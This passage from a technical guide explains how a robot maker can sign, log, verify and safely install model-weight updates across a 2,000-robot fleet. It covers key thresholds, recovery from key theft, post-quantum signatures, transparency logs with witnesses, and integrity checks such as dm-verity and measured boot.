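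The robot's software also has to count keys rather than signatures. TUF's specification warns that two signatures from one key must not count twice. A company can test for this by signing a file three times with Ana's key and checking that a robot rejects it.

If two testers and two safety engineers held keys under a simple threshold of any two signatures, the testers could approve a release without the engineers. A multi-role delegation prevents this by requiring one signature from each group on the same hash, and each group can keep a spare key.

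### How much difference this would have made

*Artemis* (Moore, Kuppusamy and Cappos, 2023), an extension of TUF, introduced multi-role delegation. It also lets a device require several repositories to agree on a file, as Uptane does with its two repositories. An administrator can also fix in advance which developers' keys to trust. In a test of the Python version, these checks added about 10 milliseconds to an update.

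To estimate the benefit, Moore and colleagues took a public catalogue of 59 supply-chain attacks recorded before October 2022 and selected the 29 that targeted software update or distribution systems. They sorted these into seven types, such as a break-in at the repository or the theft of a developer's key, and judged whether each system would have stopped each type:

| System | Attacks prevented |
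|---|---|
| Sigstore | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| TUF with an online targets key | 4 of 29 (14%) |
| TUF with offline targets keys | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Artemis in its strictest configuration | 29 of 29 (100%) |

The designers of Artemis judged whether their own system would have worked from records of the attacks, without replaying them. Cappos had also helped design TUF. They assumed that every company would have set the system up correctly and kept its keys where it should.

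The comparison between 59% and 100% overstates Artemis's advantage over TUF. The TUF figures count only attacks that it stops when one signature is enough, while the strictest version of Artemis needs at least two roles and repositories to agree. Moore and colleagues report that TUF with offline keys would prevent the other 12 attacks if it required more than one signature, so a carefully configured TUF would also have stopped all 29 attacks in this catalogue. They acknowledge that requiring more than one signature everywhere isn't practical for every organisation.

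The jump from 14% to 59% is the more useful finding for a robot maker. Moving the targets key offline would have defeated all 13 repository break-ins among the 29 attacks.

Moore and colleagues leave out attacks that happen before a file reaches the repository, and Uptane's standard excludes compromised build systems. Dividing the keys wouldn't have helped with DAEMON Tools or Keenadu, because the harmful code was already in the files when the manufacturer signed them.

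### Recovering from a stolen key

Suppose the company discovers on a Tuesday that an intruder has had access to the director server since the weekend. It could recover as follows.

The company stops all updates and takes the director offline. The robots keep running the weights they have. The shutdown doesn't stop an attacker who has copied the director's keys and can intercept a robot's traffic, so the company can't rely on it for long.

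The company then works out what the robots installed. The director's inventory contains the hashes that the robots reported running, and the company compares these with the approved list. If a robot reports a hash that isn't on the list, someone should switch that robot off. Uptane's guide warns that an attacker who controls a robot's own key can send false reports, so a report of an approved hash is reassuring only if that key is safe.

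Three root key holders meet and sign a new root file that lists new director keys. Being able to replace keys this way is the main reason for having a root role. Samuel and colleagues describe how, after a break-in in 2008, the Linux distributor Fedora had to use a possibly stolen key to sign the package that replaced it. An attacker with that key could have done the same. With a separate root role, someone who steals a director key cannot authorize its replacement.

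Next, the company rebuilds the director on a new machine and issues a clean release with a higher number than any the robots have received. If the approved model is release 12 and the attacker signed metadata for a false release 13, the company publishes the release 12 weights again as release 14. The weights and manifest don't change, so their hashes and the signed test report remain valid. Only the release number in the targets file changes, and the two approvers have to sign the updated file.

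In Uptane, a vehicle looks for a new root file in the image repository only when the director gives it something to install. So if the stolen key belongs to the image repository and there is no new model to send, Uptane's guide recommends a dummy update that changes only a version number.

The guide also recommends updating every vehicle by hand after a key theft. For 2,000 robots at an hour each, 20 technicians would need two and a half weeks. Manual updates seem excessive if the attacker had only the director's online keys and every processor performed full verification, because the attacker could have installed only approved releases. If the attacker could also approve files, or if any processor used partial verification, the company should send the technicians. A compromised robot can falsely report that it accepted the new keys, and without trusted hardware the company can't detect this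 remotely.

### Robots that were switched off

A robot stored in a crate for eight months misses all of this. When someone turns it on, it still has the old root file and trusts the stolen keys.

TUF lets a robot with an outdated root file catch up. If the robot has version 3 and the company is now on version 6, it downloads versions 4, 5 and 6 in order and checks that the keys in each version signed the next. The docs.rs documentation for tough, a TUF client library, notes that the root file shipped with a program can be out of date because the client works its way up to the latest one. The company therefore has to keep every old root file available for as long as any robot might need it.

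Until the robot installs the new root files, someone who controls the local network could block them and offer it metadata signed with the stolen keys. The root file expires after one year, which limits how long this attack can work. A company that stores robots for long periods could set a shorter expiry, or have a technician install the current root file by cable before each robot returns to service.

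### If the root itself is lost

If a thief has one or two of the five root keys, the remaining holders replace them and the matter ends there.

If three keys are destroyed, nobody can sign a new root file. Updates continue as normal until the current root file expires, so the company has up to a year to visit 2,000 robots and install a new root by hand, which is expensive but not dangerous.

A thief who has three keys can publish a root file that lists only the thief's keys, and any robot that accepts it will reject the company's updates from then on. TUF's specification advises assuming that the attackers have already installed malware and taken over the affected machines, and calls safe recovery nearly impossible. The company should tell its customers to switch the robots off, then reinstall everything by a route that doesn't depend on the software already on them. It should write this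 plan and decide who can order the shutdown before any keys are stolen.

### If the mathematics fails

Thresholds and offline storage protect against key theft, but they don't help if an attacker can calculate a private key from the public one. If all five root keys use the same signature scheme, an attacker who can break one can break all five without access to the stored private keys.

This possibility was mostly a worry about future quantum computers until December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in algorithms they did not name. Tests of unreleased models revealed the weaknesses, which the two companies said were no immediate threat to the public. NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected because they rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

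NIST's own timetable is much slower. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out the agency's plan in October, before the disclosure. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), NIST will deprecate the older public-key schemes after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. Ivezic notes in *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026) that the first date applies to RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main families in use today, at every approved key size, so switching to longer keys won't extend the deadline.

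Stricter deadlines apply to the US government's most sensitive systems, which must use post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*). A company that sells warehouse robots has no such duty, but a robot built in 2026 could easily still be working in 2036. After the December disclosure, waiting until 2031 to start would be unwise.

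### Choosing a post-quantum signature

Three schemes are realistic choices for signing updates. The sizes below are for one common setting of each, with a current scheme for comparison:

| Scheme | Based on | Public key | Signature | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (current) | elliptic curves | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | vulnerable to a large quantum computer |
| ML-DSA-65 | lattices (grids of points in many dimensions) | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | relies on newer mathematics |
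| SLH-DSA-128s | hash functions | 32 bytes | 7,856 bytes | slow to sign |
| LMS, 1,024 signatures per key | hash functions | 56 bytes | 1,452 bytes | the signer must never reuse a one-time key |

For a 14 GB model, signature size hardly matters. With the thresholds used here, a robot that checked all four roles in both repositories would verify 13 signatures. In SLH-DSA, these would total about 102 KB, or 0.0007% of the download. Signature size matters more for a motor controller with little memory.

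LMS needs the most care because its private key is a large set of one-time keys, and anyone who sees two different messages signed with the same one-time key may be able to forge a third. The signing device therefore has to keep an exact count of the keys it has used. If an engineer restores the device from last week's backup, the count goes back a week and the device starts reusing keys. The cryptography company PQShield singles out backups as a problem in its slides (2024) and recommends SLH-DSA where possible. According to an IETF draft, in many cases only purpose-built hardware is likely to be able to manage the count safely.

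An LMS key can also sign only a limited number of times. A key limited to 1,024 signatures would last almost 20 years for a company that publishes one release a week, but only 43 days for a timestamp role that signs every hour. Larger limits are available, but a key that can sign more times produces larger signatures. *Stateful Hash-Based Signature (SHBS) Benchmark Data for XMSS and LMS* (Romansky, Mazzuchi and Sarkani, 2025) provides measurements for choosing among the settings.

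For the example company, ML-DSA suits the online roles, which sign constantly and whose keys the root can replace. SLH-DSA suits the root and the approvers because they sign so rarely that its slowness doesn't matter. It also relies only on hash functions, which the company already has to trust for its known-good hashes. LMS best suits code that the robot's processor checks at startup, if the company keeps the key in hardware designed for it.

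The root keys can also use different signature schemes. Suppose two of the five keys use ML-DSA, two use SLH-DSA and one uses the present scheme. If any one scheme fails, the attacker gains at most two keys and the company still has at least three, so it can recover as it did after losing Ana's and Ben's. TUF allows this because the root file records the scheme for each key, but every robot needs software that can check all three schemes.

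Few validated products support ML-DSA so far. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) examined 854 records of cryptographic products that had passed US government validation. Only 14 covered ML-DSA, eight for software and six for hardware security modules. Six of the eight software certificates dated from November 2026. Validation is also slow. OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, added ML-DSA in April 2025 and received its validation certificate about 19 months later. A robot maker whose customers don't require validated products can start sooner with unvalidated software.

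### When the root key is fixed in silicon

The boot chain's first check is the hardest part to change because it runs from code fixed in the processor. Manufacturers often fix the public key too, by storing its hash in fuses that nobody can reset. The security consultancy Encryption Consulting points out that if the processor's fixed code supports only RSA or a common elliptic-curve scheme, the algorithm may be impossible to change on devices already shipped.

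The company can still protect its updates, because the software that checks new weights runs later in the startup sequence and can be replaced. An ordinary update can give it post-quantum public keys and the code to use them. After that, a forged signature in the old scheme wouldn't get harmful weights past the updater. It could still get a harmful startup program past the processor if the attacker could write that program to the robot's disk, either through another software flaw or in person. Preventing that requires replacing the board.

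The company has to send out the new keys before anyone breaks the old signature scheme, because the update that introduces them must be signed with that scheme. After a break, the robots couldn't distinguish a genuine migration from a false one, and the company would have to visit each of the 2,000 robots with a cable. It should send the new keys to the existing fleet now, even if it won't be ready to sign with them for another year. For new robots, it should buy processors that can check a post-quantum signature at startup.

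## Publishing approved hashes in an append-only log

A thief who has both approvers' keys and controls the update servers can sign harmful weights and send them to a single robot. The company might never notice, because the other 1,999 robots would get the genuine release. An append-only log makes this hard to do in secret. The company enters the manifest hash of every release in a list whose past entries nobody can change without detection, and robots install only releases that come with proof of being on the list. The thief would therefore have to add the harmful release to the list, where anyone watching can see it.

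Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, which extended such logs to the company's Android apps, calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and a log entry a "certificate of intent". A file can carry the company's valid signature even if the company never meant to release it.

### From submission to proof

A log entry can be short. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* describes entries with four lines: the file's hash, the type of hash, the name of the software package and its version number. The example company would submit the manifest hash, the model's name and the release number.

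The log server adds the entry to the end of a Merkle tree, recalculates the root and signs a log head, which contains the log's name, the number of entries and the new root. It then returns an inclusion proof, which consists of the hashes needed to recompute that root from the entry. The company sends the entry, the proof and the signed head to the robots with the release. Each robot uses the proof to check the entry against the root in the head, as it would check one chunk of a weights file.

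A proof in a log with about one million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, the same as a proof for one training demonstration out of 970,000. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. C2SP's *tlog cosignature*, a community specification, includes a sample head from a log with 20,852,163 entries, where a proof would need at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

An inclusion proof doesn't show whether someone has altered the rest of the log since yesterday. For that, an auditor asks for a consistency proof. Suppose the log had four entries when the auditor last looked, with root h1234, and now has six. The server sends h56, the combined hash of the two new entries, and the auditor checks that

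H(h1234 | h56) = new root

If it does, the first four entries are unchanged, because altering any of them would have changed h1234. Most pairs of log sizes don't divide as neatly, so their proofs need more hashes, but a proof for a log of a million entries never needs more than 21.

Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* (2023), about the log for its phone firmware, recommends checking the log's consistency before checking inclusion. The *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, also from Google, treats the consistency check as optional for phone owners because outside parties run it continually. Robots can also leave this check to outside parties, but only if those parties see the same log as the robots.

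### When the log has two histories

An intruder who controls the log server can show robot 17 a log in which entry 5,001 is the hash of harmful weights, and show auditors a log in which that entry is harmless. Both logs only ever add entries and all their proofs check out, so nobody finds the harmful entry unless an auditor happens to compare log heads with robot 17. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) describes the same weakness in Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates.

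The usual defence is to have independent witnesses co-sign each log head. A witness stores the last head it signed for each log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. C2SP's *tlog witness* requires the witness to refuse a head that has the same size but a different root, and allows it to keep the failed request as possible evidence of misbehaviour. A witness that has already signed the auditors' version with 5,001 entries will therefore never sign robot 17's version, and a robot that requires enough co-signatures will reject it.

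According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but it takes a group to rule out the log having two histories. The size of the group matters less than how many co-signatures robots and auditors require. A Hacker News commenter, agwa, points out that if robots accept log heads signed by any 3 of 10 witnesses, auditors have to require 8 of 10. Otherwise, an intruder could get three witnesses to sign one history and the other seven to sign another.

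If robots and auditors both require k signatures from n witnesses, an intruder needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses, who sign both histories, to get away with it. The company also has to allow for witnesses that are offline:

| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses it can withstand | Offline witnesses it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
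| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Requiring signatures from a bare majority of witnesses protects against two conflicting versions of the log only if every witness is honest. If the company can find seven witnesses, requiring five of them to sign is a better choice for a fleet.

Software that requires proofs from several logs must also check that they come from different log operators. OSV's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) records a failure to do this in sigstore-go, a library for checking Sigstore signatures. Before version 1.2.0, the library counted entries instead of log operators, so one compromised log could satisfy a user's requirement for several. Docker's *CVE-2026-49834* notes that Cosign, Sigstore's main signing tool, was unaffected because it requires only one log.

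### Why someone has to watch

A witness does not read the entries, so it will co-sign a head that includes a harmful release. An intruder with the signing keys can log a bad hash and give the robots a valid proof. FOSDEM's *sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency* (2025), a talk about the logging system Sigsum, assumes an attacker who controls the signing key, the distribution servers and the log server. The speaker says the log can't prevent such an attack and is meant to detect it.

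Detection requires a monitor, a program that reads every new entry and raises an alarm if the company didn't intend it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) warns that a log loses most of its benefit if nobody monitors new entries. The robot company's monitor would compare each entry under the company's name with the testers' own list of approved manifests. It should run on a separate system from the one that signs releases. Otherwise, an intruder in the signing system could switch off the monitor before publishing a release. The monitor also has to reject old log heads, since agwa notes that a dishonest log operator can hide new entries by repeatedly serving an outdated head.

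Even a prompt alarm is of little use if the robots have already installed the file. They therefore have to wait.

### A 24-hour wait

Suppose the company's robots install a release only when it has been in the log for 24 hours, and its monitor raises an alarm within one hour of a new entry. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday, an intruder with all the signing keys logs a harmful release:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
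| Saturday, 02:00 | the harmful hash enters the log |
| by 03:00 | the monitor alerts the engineer on call |
| by 09:00 | the engineer reaches the lead tester, who confirms that nobody approved the release |
| by 10:00 | every connected robot has received an order to block it |
| Sunday, 02:00 | the robots would have started installing it |

The wait before installation has to be longer than the alarm time, the human response time and the robots' checking interval combined. Here that total is 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 hours, so the company's 24-hour wait leaves 16 hours to spare. Without the wait, robots that check for updates hourly could all have started the installation before the lead tester woke up. A company whose staff don't answer the phone at weekends needs a wait of more than 24 hours.

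The robots need a reliable way to receive the order. The monitor could sign a list of blocked releases every hour, and each robot could refuse to install anything until it has a list dated after the end of the wait. An intruder who cut a robot's connection would then only delay the update. To get harmful weights installed, the intruder would have to take over the monitor as well.

The robot also has to determine when the wait began. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that the operator of its log could fake a timestamp fairly easily over short periods. Each witness co-signature has its own timestamp, so a robot can require a log head that includes the release and that enough witnesses signed at least 24 hours ago.

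The wait need not slow normal releases much. During it, the robots can download the 14 GB and the company can run its 24-hour trial on a single robot, as long as that robot is exempt from the wait and works away from the public.

### When a safety fix can't wait

Suppose the company discovers that the current release sometimes fails to detect a crouching person, and that this endangers someone once every 100,000 hours of operation (an invented rate). If all 2,000 robots work around the clock, they run for a total of 48,000 hours during a 24-hour wait, which gives a 38% chance of at least one dangerous event.

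The best response to a fault is usually to stop the robots, slow them down, or return them to an earlier release that doesn't have it, rather than to send new weights. The earlier release has already completed its waiting period, so the robots can switch to it immediately if the company's rollback rules still allow it.

If every available release has the fault and the robots can't stop, perhaps because they are moving patients or medicines, the company needs a faster way to release a fix. Cutting the wait to two hours would reduce the chance of a dangerous event to about 4%. But an intruder would use the same process, so an emergency release has to be harder to authorise than a normal one. The company could require an extra signature from an offline key reserved for emergencies, and label the log entry as an emergency. Staff who are expecting a fix will recognise the entry within minutes,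 and anyone on call who sees an unannounced one can block the release without waiting for an explanation.

### Sigstore's log and model signing

The OpenSSF Model Signing tool can record signatures in Rekor, the public log run by the Sigstore project. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the log stores the signature and the signer's short-lived certificate, and the inclusion proof is distributed with the model. People can still verify the model after the certificate expires. One stated purpose is to stop a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name.

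A robot maker that signs with its own key doesn't get this protection automatically. According to Red Hat, the tool's signature file then contains the public key or certificates but no log entry, so there is no proof of log inclusion to check. The company would have to log the release separately.

The login that Sigstore relies on to issue certificates is another weak point. Sigstore's *Threat Model* says Sigstore does not handle login account takeovers, and tells signers to watch for unauthorised use of their identity. Until recently that could be impractical. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains why one of the company's tools, AICR, moved to a newer version of the log. The older version offered no way to search for AICR's identity, so a monitor had to read every user's entries, and new ones arrived about 50 times faster than it could read them. The new version lets monitors download entries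 in bulk, which is roughly 100 times faster, so one process can keep up.

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced version 2 of Rekor, its append-only log, in October 2025. The log processes entries in batches, so it takes a few seconds to accept one, then immediately returns an inclusion proof for the signer to keep with the file. Support for witnesses came a month later, in version 2.0.1. Trail of Bits has since made a free log monitor ready for production use, which a company can run from its own GitHub account.

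The old and new logs run side by side, and according to NVIDIA's notes, AICR can fall back to signing in the old one if its settings are out of date. An intruder could also use the old log deliberately, so robots should accept proofs only from logs that the company monitors. Sigstore also plans to start a new log periodically and freeze the last one, so the company has to send its robots each new log's public key before they need it.

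### What existing systems enforce

Apple uses a log to decide which servers an iPhone may trust. Its Private Cloud Compute service runs AI models that are too large for the phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose remote attestation matches a release in the public log can decrypt it. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it.

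Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and found a component that validates the servers' attestations. But outsiders can't rebuild the published programs from source code and get identical files, so the log identifies which program a server runs, but anyone who wants to know what that program does has to reverse-engineer it. The paper also reports that Apple's servers accepted access tokens with invalid signatures, although the published source code includes a check for this. A robot maker should test its log check in the same way, by sending a robot a release that isn't in the log.

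In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on Google's servers, with an append-only list of the hardware involved. Apple said it would phase in the full protections there during a summer preview.

Google logs more software but does less to enforce checks against its logs. A Pixel phone's owner can check its firmware by connecting the phone to a computer and running a program that prints "OK" or "FAILURE", but the phone does not require this check before starting. In 2026 Google added logs for its own Android apps and for operating-system modules that it updates through its app store. Google says that if a Google-signed app is dated after 1 May 2026 and is missing from the log, it did not intend to release that app.

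For the modules, publishing to the log is separate from signing, so a stolen signing key alone isn't enough to create an entry. This is better for a robot maker than letting anyone who can sign also add log entries. Google described outside witnesses for that log as still planned.

An earlier Google design, *Android Firmware Transparency Log 1.0*, is closer to what a robot needs. The manufacturer stores inclusion proofs on the device, which Google says lets the device check them offline during an update and at every start.

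### Secrecy, offline robots and the cost of witnesses

A public log shows competitors how often a company releases new models. It can also show an unusual release two days after an accident, which journalists and lawyers would notice. The hash itself reveals nothing about the weights, but a Sigstore entry can include the signer's identity and the name of the code repository.

The company can keep the entries private and still use outside witnesses, because a witness needs only the log heads and consistency proofs. *CLL* (2026), an individual IETF draft, takes this approach. The heads still reveal the number of entries, but the company can hide its schedule by adding a meaningless entry every hour.

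A robot without a connection can still verify an update if a technician brings the weights on a drive, together with the inclusion proof and the co-signed head. Even with five post-quantum ML-DSA-65 co-signatures, the proof and head add less than 20 KB to 14 GB of weights. The technician also has to bring a fresh copy of the list of blocked releases, because the robot can't fetch it. A robot that has been in storage may also lack the current log's public key.

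Finding witnesses is harder. Transparency.dev describes a network of 15 small devices in the homes or offices of trusted people around the world. One Google team, TrustFabric, operates them all and stakes its reputation on them, so for the table above they are closer to one witness than to fifteen. In 2026, the witnesses that TrustFabric itself hosted served transparency.dev's development and staging lists on a best-effort basis, and a production version was still in preparation.

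Other operators are at a similar stage. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists a staging witness that has handled 600 requests per second and 50,000 logs in load tests, but its production witness has no launch date. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* says nobody is on call if the Navigli witness fails. The load tests suggest that a witness needs little computing power. The main expense is keeping someone on call overnight, and a robot maker that refuses updates without co-signatures can't depend on volunteers for that.

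It could pay for the service. Cloudflare already audits WhatsApp's log of encryption keys, as *Auditing Key Transparency* (Galicer, Meunier and Lewi) describes. An insurer or a safety certification body might also be willing to run a witness, since both would want reliable evidence after an accident.

### A public log or a shared private one

A robot maker could instead run a private log that only it, the fleet owner and a regulator can read. Software for running a private log exists. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list log monitoring in its privately run version of Sigstore, with AI model signing as a preview feature. Microsoft runs its own signing ledger, which is meant to issue receipts proving that an entry is in the ledger, according to IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025).

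| | Public log | Shared private log |
|---|---|---|
| Who can spot a bad entry | anyone | the maker, the fleet owner and the regulator |
| What outsiders learn | release dates, and often the signer's identity | nothing, or only the log's size |
| Who keeps it running | the log's operator; Sigstore aims for 99.5% availability | the maker or a contractor |
| Main weakness | few strangers will study one company's entries | members may trust each other and stop checking |

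Sigstore's availability target for its older log would allow about 44 hours of downtime a year, which is tolerable for routine releases but awkward for an emergency one.

Most potential readers of a public log add little oversight, because they can see that release 15 exists but cannot tell whether the company approved it. The fleet owner can ask the company, and has a strong reason to, because its employees work beside the robots. A regulator is unlikely to respond to an alarm outside office hours, but it could store the log heads and use them in a later investigation to check that nobody had rewritten the log's history.

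With only those three as witnesses, the maker can't safely accept two signatures out of three. An intruder who took over the maker's systems would control one witness, and could get the fleet owner to sign one history and the regulator to sign another. Requiring all three signatures would prevent that, but the regulator's server could then hold up every update. A private log with several outside witnesses avoids both problems and keeps the entries confidential. This is probably the best arrangement for the example company, although in late 2026 the company would have to pay some of those witnesses or persuade its customers to run them.

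## Checking the weights on the robot before and after installation

A signed and logged release protects a robot only if the robot checks the release properly and then runs the same bytes it checked. For the example fleet, this takes nine steps.

### The procedure, step by step

1. Fetch and check the update metadata. The robot gets the time from an authenticated source and performs full verification on the metadata from both repositories. If a file has expired or the repositories list different hashes, the robot discards the new metadata and keeps its previous copy. Uptane recommends returning an error code that identifies the type of attack, which helps the company tell an outage from an intrusion.

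2. Check the manifest signature and the log proof. The robot checks the approvers' signatures, the log proof with its witness signatures, and the current list of blocked releases. Until the 24-hour wait is over, it can download the files but not install them. If a signature or proof is wrong, it rejects the release and raises an alarm.

3. Compare versions. The release counter must be at least as high as the current one, which blocks rollback attacks, and the hardware type in the metadata must match the robot's own. Without the hardware check, as Uptane's *Best Practices* warns, an attacker who controls the director could install genuine files on the wrong type of device. The robot rejects a mismatch and reports it, although the cause may just be a mistake in the inventory.

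4. Download to a spare partition and hash each chunk on arrival. The current model keeps running from its own partition. If one of the 3,500 chunks fails, the robot discards it and fetches it again, from another server if necessary, which costs 4 MB instead of 14 GB. It stops at the file length in the manifest, so a server can't fill its disk. It also monitors the speed, as Uptane requires, because a server sending 10 kB per second could drag out the download for 16 days without ever causing an error. If the speed stays too low, the robot alerts the company.

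5. Compare the complete files with their known-good hashes. The robot reads the files back from the disk, hashes them, and looks for any file that the manifest doesn't list. If this check fails after every chunk passed, the disk may be faulty or another program may have changed the files. The robot erases the partition and tries once more. After a second failure, it asks for a technician.

6. Switch while parked. The robot waits until it is on its dock with an empty gripper, enough battery charge and an intact copy of the previous release. If it is busy, it postpones the switch. It then starts the new release once, while its startup setting still points to the old one, so a crash or power cut returns it to the old release. An engineer replying to hadiaali's *How are you handling firmware updates on fleet robots without bricking one?* describes doing this with robot firmware.

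7. Check again at loading. The robot verifies the weights as it reads them into memory, both now and at every later start. *Assuring Vehicle Update Integrity* (2020) proposes the same for cars, with firmware checks at startup as well as during updates. If the check fails, the robot refuses to load the files and checks the previous release instead. If that fails too, it stays parked.

8. Run a motion self-test. The robot first runs the model on recorded camera images and compares the outputs with those the testers got, allowing for small differences between GPUs. It then moves its arm slowly through a fixed sequence in empty space and compares the joint sensors' readings with the expected ones. This should catch a badly calibrated camera or arm software that expects different units. If the test fails, the robot stops the arm and goes back to the previous release.

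9. Report the loaded hash. The robot makes the new release its default and sends the server a signed report. Under Uptane's standard, such a report includes the installed file's hash and length, the latest time the device could verify, any attack it detected, and a number that changes with every update cycle so that nobody can reuse an old report. If the report doesn't get through, the robot keeps working and sends it again. The server should list the robot's version as unknown until then.

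The robot also sends a report when an earlier step fails. Otherwise the company would see that some robots were still on the old release but not know why.

*OTA Model Update* describes switching models while the robot is moving. Parking the robot for the switch instead interrupts its work for a few minutes, but it leaves time for the self-test, and the robot doesn't need enough memory to hold two 14 GB models at once.

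Some releases also include firmware for the motor controllers, and a robot that updates only half its processors could run a combination nobody tested. Uptane's *Best Practices* suggests a two-phase commit. The main computer waits for every processor to confirm that it can install its part, then orders them all to switch. If one doesn't confirm, they all keep the old version. This works only if every processor has room for both versions and the main computer hasn't been compromised.

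### When to keep running the old model

In most of these failures, the robot rejects the new release and keeps running the old one. This is usually safer than stopping because the failure is evidence only about the new files, while the old ones passed their tests and have worked since. As with expired metadata, stopping would let an attacker halt the fleet, in this case by corrupting a download. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if the robot is holding a heavy part above a bench or blocking a fire exit.

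The robot shouldn't carry on with its current model in the following cases:

- The current weights are the ones that failed the check. The robot should try the previous release.
- The company has blocked the current release because it endangers people.
- A technician has changed the hardware, for example by fitting a longer gripper, and only the new release supports it.
- The startup checks suggest that someone has altered the checking software itself, so its results are worthless.

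If no safe release is available, the robot should stop in a controlled way. It might put down its load, lower its arm and then cut power to the motors. The separate speed and force controller should handle the stop, since it doesn't depend on the model.

### The gap between check and use

Suppose the update program hashes the weights at 02:00 and gets the approved value. A second later, another program on the robot renames the file and gives a harmful file the original name. At 02:01 the control software opens the file with that name and loads the harmful weights. The robot's records show a successful check, which was correct when it ran.

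The attacker can write the harmful 14 GB file days earlier and rename it within that minute, since renaming takes milliseconds. If the robot checks its weights only at installation, the gap lasts until the next restart, which could be weeks away.

Checking the weights just before loading them shortens the gap between the check and the load but doesn't close it. *Securing AI Models on Edge Devices*, by Thistle, a company that sells update software, recommends verifying the model file's signature at every startup before the application loads it. Its example runs the verification as a separate command, so if the application then opens the file by name, someone could still replace the file between the two steps.

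Many loading programs also map the file into memory instead of copying it. The operating system then reads each part from the disk when the program first needs it, and may discard that part and read it again later. The robot may therefore still read from the file long after loading seems to have finished.

### Ways to close the gap

The simplest measure is to store the weights on a partition mounted read-only. This stops ordinary programs from changing them, even by accident. But an intruder with administrator rights can make the partition writable, and someone who connects a cable to the robot can bypass the operating system. A read-only partition also doesn't detect changes that have already happened.

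dm-verity, a feature of Linux, adds detection. It divides a partition into blocks, typically of 4 KB, and builds a Merkle tree over them. Whenever the robot reads a block from the disk, the operating system hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. If the result is wrong, the read fails and the harmful data never reaches the control software. The 14 GB of weights would make about 3.4 million blocks, and the tree would take up another 110 MB.

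The robot still needs a trustworthy copy of the root hash because, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity*, nothing else establishes authenticity beyond that point. The company can include the hash in the signed manifest, or sign it separately and have the operating system check the signature.

Some dm-verity settings would weaken the protection. One logs a corrupted block but still lets the program read it, which may be useful in a laboratory but not on a robot. Another saves processing time by checking each block only the first time the robot reads it. According to the documentation, this misses tampering while the system is running. A third restarts the computer when it finds corruption, so a robot with one damaged block could restart forever unless extra software prevents it. For a control model, it is better to let the read fail and fall back to the other partition.

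fs-verity works similarly on single files. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* explains that turning it on makes a file read-only, after which the operating system checks everything it reads from that file against a Merkle tree. A program can also get the file's hash almost instantly, however large the file is. This isn't the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the contents, so the manifest has to list it as well.

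By itself, fs-verity protects only against accidental corruption. An attacker can't edit a protected file but can replace it with another protected file that has its own valid hash tree. The loader therefore has to open the file, get the hash of the open file, compare it with the hash in the manifest, and read the weights without reopening the file by name. The Linux kernel documentation suggests keeping the software that does this check on a partition protected by dm-verity.

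The last option is to copy the weights into memory, hash that copy, and run the model from the same copy. This works with any file system, and changes on the disk don't affect the model once the copy is complete.

| Method | When it checks the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only partition | never | an intruder with administrator rights can undo it |
| dm-verity | whenever the robot reads a block from disk | changing one file means replacing the whole partition image |
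| fs-verity | whenever the robot reads part of the file from disk | trusted software has to compare the file's hash with the manifest |
| Hashing at load | once, on the copy in memory | the robot has to read all 14 GB before it can start |

dm-verity on two dedicated partitions probably suits the example company best. Each partition holds one complete release, including stats.json and the other small files, and the robot switches between them. fs-verity would suit a company that often replaces small adapters but rarely changes the main weights.

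### What protects the checking software

All these methods depend on the operating system and the loader. Anyone who can replace the loader can remove the hash comparison, so something has to check the loader first. If the company includes the loader, the public keys and the dm-verity settings in the signed operating system, secure boot checks the loader and the boot chain extends to the weights.

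The secure startup program and the keys that the device trusts need special protection. The processor designer Arm, in its terminology for firmware updates, describes an isolated environment that keeps both in storage ordinary software can't reach. This environment can also restore the device if a newly installed image fails.

Secure boot stops unapproved software from starting but doesn't tell the fleet server what started. Measured boot keeps a record for that purpose. Before each program runs, the previous one hashes it and adds the hash to a register in a security chip, often a trusted platform module (TPM). The chip updates the register with this rule:

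new value = H(old value | hash of the next program)

Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears it. If someone replaces the loader, the register gets a different value. A program that runs later could restore the expected value only by finding an input that hashes to it, which is infeasible.

Remote attestation lets the fleet server check this record. The server sends the robot a random number, and the security chip signs that number together with the register values, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The server then compares the values with those of an approved robot. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an earlier response. The server also needs a record of which chip belongs to which robot, since a compromised robot could otherwise forward the request to an uncompromised one and return its response.

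### Why a compromised robot can report any hash

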